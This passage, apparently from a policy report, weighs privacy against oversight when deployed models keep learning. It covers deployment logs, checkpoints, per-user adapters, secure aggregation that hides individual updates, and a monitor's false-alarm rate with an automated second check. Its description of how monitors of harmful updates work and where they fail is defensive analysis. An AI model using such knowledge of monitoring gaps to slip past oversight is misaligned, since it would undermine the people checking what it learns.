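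The Oxford Martin initiative proposes detailed logs of what a model learns in deployment. These logs would make investigations easier, but they could also contain a great deal about users. Saved checkpoints raise a similar problem, because deleting a user's conversations doesn't remove what the weights have learned from them. Each old copy may retain some of that information, so a developer who keeps a long history for rollbacks also keeps more personal information.

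Separate adapters simplify deletion because the developer can delete the user's adapter and its saved versions. But an adapter that has learned from one person is a record of that person, and a tool that describes the adapter in words could reveal private details. If encryption hides individual updates, as in secure aggregation, staff can't trace the harm to a particular user.

False alarms make the privacy problem worse. Under the assumptions for the shared model, staff would examine the data behind about 105 harmless updates for each harmful one they caught, and the data behind each update could include conversations from thousands of people. With an automated second check, staff would read only the data behind updates that failed both checks, so most of these conversations would go unread.
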